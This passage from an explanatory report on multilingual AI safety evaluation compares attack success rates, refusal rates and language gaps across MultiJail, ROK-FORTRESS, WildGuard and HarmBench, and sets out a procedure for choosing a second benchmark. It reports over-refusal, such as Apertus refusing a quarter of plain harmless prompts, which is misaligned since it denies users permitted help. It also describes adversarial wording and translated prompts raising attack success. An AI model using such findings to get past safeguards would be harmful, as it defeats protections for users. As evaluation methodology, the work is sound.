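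The two figures use different measures as well as different prompts. The 10-point figure is a fall in the severity-weighted risk score, while the 0.9-point figure is a fall in the share of requests that the models didn't refuse. The team also reports that refusals of the adversarial prompts were about 7 points more common in Korean in both groups. If refusals are used for both sets of prompts, the average effect still shrinks from about 7 points to 0.9, so the change of measure explains only part of the gap between the two figures. For the closed models, the effect shrinks from about 7 points to 4.5, which suggests that the wording of the prompts mattered somewhat for them too.

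Adversarial wording can also change which of two models looks safer. On localised HarmBench requests, Neuwinger and colleagues measured an ASR of 1.8% for Apertus v1.5 8B and 11.9% for Olmo 3.1 32B. Adding adversarial wording raised the rates to 24.6% and 16.6%. Apertus v1.5 refused 25.1% of the plain harmless prompts but only 8.7% of harmless prompts with adversarial wording. Its refusals therefore seem to depend at least as much on a request's wording as on its purpose.

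In *ROK-FORTRESS*, translation made adversarial prompts less effective, but most of the models in the WildGuard comparison failed more often on translated prompts. The prompts' histories may explain the difference, though nobody has tested this directly. Experts had refined the *ROK-FORTRESS* prompts until they worked well in English, while the WildGuard originals had been public long enough for developers to train against them.

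### Old results and newer models

The date of a benchmark result also matters. In 2023, Deng and colleagues tested two models on MultiJail and found gaps between low- and high-resource languages of about 11 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for GPT-4 (10.16% against 3.60%). Researchers still cite these figures as evidence of a language gap, but both models date from June 2023.

Lee and colleagues repeated the test on 13 newer models. They say all 13 were released in 2025 and 2026, although Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B date from 2024. The table shows the difference in unsafe answers between the low-resource and high-resource languages.

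| Models | Low-resource minus high-resource |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.5 to 0.04 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3 | −1.5 to −0.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8.8 points |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 9.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 points |

The gap that Deng and colleagues found had disappeared in most of the leading models. The paper states that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a gap within 1 point of zero, but it lists a gap of 2.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gaps remained in Mistral Large 3 and two small models. These results fit the previous section's finding that many recent models are least safe in English.

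Over all 13 models, the rates were 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. Lee and colleagues report that this 2.3-point difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.24). That p-value is close to what 945 answers per group would give, the number one model produces by answering 315 prompts in three languages. With the answers of all 13 models, a difference of this size would be hard to attribute to chance. The individual results are more informative than the average, because the three models with the largest gaps account for all of it, and the other ten have an average gap slightly below zero.

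A small gap between low- and high-resource languages can also hide a large gap with English. Neuwinger and colleagues ran MultiJail on Olmo 3 7B and found unsafe answers to 0.6% of prompts in English, 6.8% in the other high-resource languages and 6.0% in the low-resource languages. The measure in the table would show almost no gap for Olmo, although the model gave unsafe answers about ten times as often outside English. The comparison with English is the relevant one for a study of transfer from English tuning.

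Using the same prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues found a gap of 17.4 points in their rerun, while Neuwinger and colleagues found one of about 3 points. Different judges are a likely cause, or different rules for irrelevant answers, which a small model gives more often in Javanese or Swahili than in Italian. Before concluding that a gap has closed since 2023, a tester should grade old and new models with the same judge. If the old model is no longer available, the tester can regrade any saved answers.

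The gap on MultiJail may also have closed partly because developers trained on its prompts, which have been public for three years, or on similar requests. Testing on a newer set with the same kinds of requests would help show how much of the improvement is general.

Developers run their own safety tests before each release, but an overall score can't show how safety varies by language. Anthropic, for example, reports that Claude Opus 5 had high rates of harmless answers to single harmful requests, and that its rate of refusing benign requests was among the lowest of recent models. A model can have a high overall rate and still do poorly in Hausa if Hausa makes up a small part of the test. To compare a developer's results with those on MultiJail, a reader would need the rate in each language, the number of prompts and how they were translated.

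Anthropic found that its safety instructions on claude.ai made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the programming interface (API) without them. Outside researchers often test models through the API, so their results can differ from what people experience on the website, even with the same model and prompts.

### Choosing the second benchmark

A second benchmark is most useful when the tester knows how it differs from the first. If the languages, the judge, and the source and style of the prompts all change at once, a disagreement between the two benchmarks is almost impossible to explain. When choosing the second benchmark, the tester should start from what else could have produced the first result.

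| Possible explanation for the first result | A second test that would help |
|---|---|
| Tuning taught refusals but didn't reduce toxic language | Toxic texts to continue, such as RTP-LX, in the same languages |
| The model had trained on the English prompts | New requests in the same categories of harm |
| The adversarial wording works better in one language | The same requests in plain wording |
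| The test prompts resemble the tuning data | Harmful requests written by another team, such as MultiJail |
| The gap belongs to older models | The same prompts and judge with current models |

The procedure is then fairly short:

1. Write down the conclusion to be checked and the result that would count against it. For English tuning and Slovenian, that might be a relative reduction at least 10 points smaller than in English.
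2. Choose a benchmark that differs in the suspected respect, and keep the languages, judge and model settings the same.
3. Run it on the untuned model first. If the model already gives almost no unsafe answers, the benchmark can't show much improvement, and the tester needs harder prompts.
4. Run both benchmarks before and after tuning, with harmless prompts in every language.
5. If the results disagree, take a sample of prompts from one benchmark and change only the feature in question, as Lee and colleagues did with prompt style.

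Keeping the judge the same is especially important. Neuwinger and colleagues had three judges grade the same sample of answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on WildGuard prompts, the estimated change in ASR from English to translated prompts was −0.2 points with one judge, −2.8 with another and +4.0 with the third. A tester who changed both the benchmark and the judge could mistake such a difference between judges for an effect of the prompts.

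When two benchmarks still disagree, the tester should report both results rather than average them. The mean of a refusal test and a toxicity test doesn't estimate the risk of either kind of harm, and it would hide a case like Apertus, where one score improved while the other got worse.
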